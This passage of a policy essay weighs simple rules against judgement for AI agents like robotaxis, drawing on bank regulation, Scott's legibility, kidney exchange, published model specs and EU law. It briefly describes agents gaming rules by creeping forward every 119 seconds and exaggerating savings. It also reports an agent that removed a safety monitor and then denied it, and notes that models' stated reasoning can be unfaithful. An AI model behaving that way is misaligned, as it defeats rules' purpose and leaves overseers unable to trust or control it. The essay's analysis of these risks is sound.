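Robotaxi companies can record millions of ordinary encounters, so the argument from scarce data is weak for everyday driving. It is stronger for rare events such as a citywide power cut. Simulation can supply the missing data only for situations that its designers thought to include. The simulations for the ACAS X prototype, for example, did not include parallel approaches.

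The banking evidence is also limited. The results for large banks were preliminary and came from a single crisis. They concern measures that predict trouble, whereas a rule of the road has to coordinate people's actions. They are a reason to distrust complicated estimates based on little data, but they do not show that simple coordination performs better in general.

### Gaming and unforeseen cases

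Supporters of simple financial rules consider them easier to monitor and harder to game, according to Kwak's (2012) account of the debate. The bank in the example could game either measure. If it sells its government bonds and lends the money to risky borrowers, its risk-weighted ratio falls from 10 to 4 per cent but its leverage ratio stays at 4 per cent, so a regulator who watched only leverage would miss the added risk. If the bank is instead allowed to set the weights with its own model, and the model halves the weight on loans, its risk-weighted ratio doubles to 20 per cent although the bank is no safer.

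Haldane and Madouros accept that a leverage limit encourages the first trick, and they suggest giving the two ratios more equal standing. A bank then has to satisfy both, which makes each trick less useful. Even a simple limit can be set at the wrong level. Haldane and Madouros calculate that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7 per cent to guard against failure in the crisis, but the international minimum was 3 per cent.

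AI agents may be especially good at finding gaps in rules, because optimisation favours whatever raises their score. Under the rule "clear the lane within two minutes", a car could stop and creep forward a few centimetres every 119 seconds, and its operator could claim that it had never stood still for two minutes. A court applying the standard "without good reason" would not accept this. The city could keep both, applying the rule in ordinary cases and the standard to cars that obey the rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

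Simple rules also miss cases that nobody foresaw. Haldane and Madouros therefore wanted fewer but more experienced supervisors, with more room for judgement. Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, reports that many people misread the speech as a plea for simpler rules alone, when Haldane was offering bankers simpler rules in exchange for structural reform. The speech mentions options such as limiting banks' size and separating ordinary from investment banking. The equivalent for vehicles would be to change the street so that a simple rule is enough, for instance by fencing off a lane for automated cars.

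### Who writes the rules

A simple, public rule can still be unfair. Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) describes how motoring interests in American cities in the 1920s campaigned to restrict where people could cross the street, and helped popularise "jaywalking" as a term of ridicule. Anyone could learn the resulting rules, but they placed the burden on pedestrians, who had previously walked where they liked. If robotaxi companies draft the conventions for their own cars, pedestrians will have reason to ask who represented their interests.

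The political scientist James Scott gave a broader warning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began replacing mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which officials could count and manage easily. The first planting grew well, but later ones did much worse because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil healthy. Villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which had never appeared in the officials' tables.

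Unlike roboticists, Scott used "legibility" to mean how easily an authority can see and control a society. Pedestrians gain control when agents are made legible to them, but may lose some when they are made legible to agents, as at a crossing that worked only for people carrying a tracking device. Scott's warning applies to optimised schemes as well as to simple rules, since an optimiser also fails to account for whatever its designers did not measure.

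Another of Scott's examples counts directly against strict rule-following. When Parisian taxi drivers wanted to protest, they all obeyed every article of the traffic code, and traffic came to a halt. The written rules worked only because drivers usually added some common sense. Self-driving cars that followed the code to the letter might also stop traffic.

Informal habits can also favour whoever is boldest or knows the area best. A visitor, a child or a blind pedestrian may depend on a written right of way because they cannot negotiate by eye contact. Designers could keep that right of way and still let people waive it, as drivers do when they wave someone through at a four-way stop.

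### Who pays for the lost performance

People who lose out because agents follow a simple rule also have a claim, and kidney exchange shows that it can be strong. Suppose four patients, A, B, C and D, each have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is not a match. A could swap donors with B or C, and B could also swap with D. If the earliest patients to register go first, A and B swap, and C and D get no kidney. A search through all the possible swaps pairs A with C and B with D, so all four get a kidney.

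C and D would have a strong objection to the simple rule itself, even though nobody had broken it. Britain's kidney sharing scheme uses an optimising program to choose swaps according to published priorities. Patients cannot work out the result themselves, but they can know what the program is designed to achieve and check that their own medical data are right. Opacity is much easier to accept here than at a crossing, because nobody has to predict the result within seconds to stay safe.

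On the road, the losses are usually smaller and more widely spread. If a rule delays 20,000 passengers a day by two seconds each, they lose about 11 hours in total. Philosophers disagree about whether many tiny losses can ever outweigh a serious injury to one person. But if strict rules make robotaxis so slow that passengers go back to driving themselves, some people will be killed or injured in crashes that the robotaxis would have avoided. Nobody can identify these victims in advance, so officials can easily overlook them when deciding on a rule.

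### What developers and expert bodies have published

The Singapore Consensus includes legibility among its ten principles for managing AI agents. It says developers should build interfaces that explain an agent's plans, its choice of tools and its intermediate steps, and deployers should decide which important decisions the agent must flag to users as they happen. Where several agents share a task, it calls for industry-wide conventions for how they interact and explain their actions. It does not require the agents' methods to be simple. It also cites research in which models' written reasoning did not always match how they reached their answers.

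AI companies have faced a similar choice between rules and judgement when they decide how a single model should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from its model, generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It acknowledges that judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability", and gives three situations in which clear rules make most sense:

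- Errors would be so costly that people need to be able to predict and evaluate what the model does.
- The model's own judgement may not be robust enough.
- Without firm commitments, others would have an incentive to manipulate the model.

A car approaching a pedestrian fits the first description. Agents from different developers meeting for the first time fit the second, because in the cat-and-dog game they were often confident about signals that their partners read differently. The third can arise in cases like the café's, where the agent could get a slot by exaggerating its savings.

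Anthropic also publishes Claude's constitution so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours it intended. The law professor Yuval Shany agrees that the document helps with accountability, even where it gives broad principles instead of clear-cut rules. But according to Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, it also generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators. Publishing a rule like this lets people see whose interests come first without giving them a say in it.

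OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. But the detailed guidance that OpenAI retired was mostly about style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one and still much more rule-based than Anthropic's constitution.

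Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that privately decides what people "really" want takes the decision away from them. OpenAI says the model should instead point out what a user may have overlooked and let her decide. The new version also tells models to keep their actions legible and not to get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task, a rule that matters when agents work in teams.

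OpenAI gives a reason for this approach that recalls Hayek. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI does not want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If the company trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

A published document also lets people measure how far behaviour falls short of it. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s per cent. The company says its current models do not yet fully follow the new Model Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the new version appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

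Other developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents are both too long to count as public rules for strangers in the street. They can guide an agent's behaviour, but two robotaxis from different companies stuck nose to nose would still need a convention about which one reverses.

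### What the law requires

European law gives people some rights to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company that relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such decisions must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

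In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had turned a woman down because of an automated credit check. The European Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The £42 figure in the loading-bay example is an explanation of this kind. American lenders must also give specific reasons when they refuse credit. These duties help people find mistakes, but they do not require the decision to follow a rule that applicants could have known beforehand.

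The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to override it and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation, but it excludes the Act's critical-infrastructure category, which includes safety components used in managing road traffic. The program that ran a radio-controlled crossing could therefore be high-risk without its operator having to give a pedestrian an explanation under Article 86. If a car hit her, she would probably have to rely on ordinary liability law, and in a negligence claim the court would decide afterwards whether the operator had taken reasonable care.
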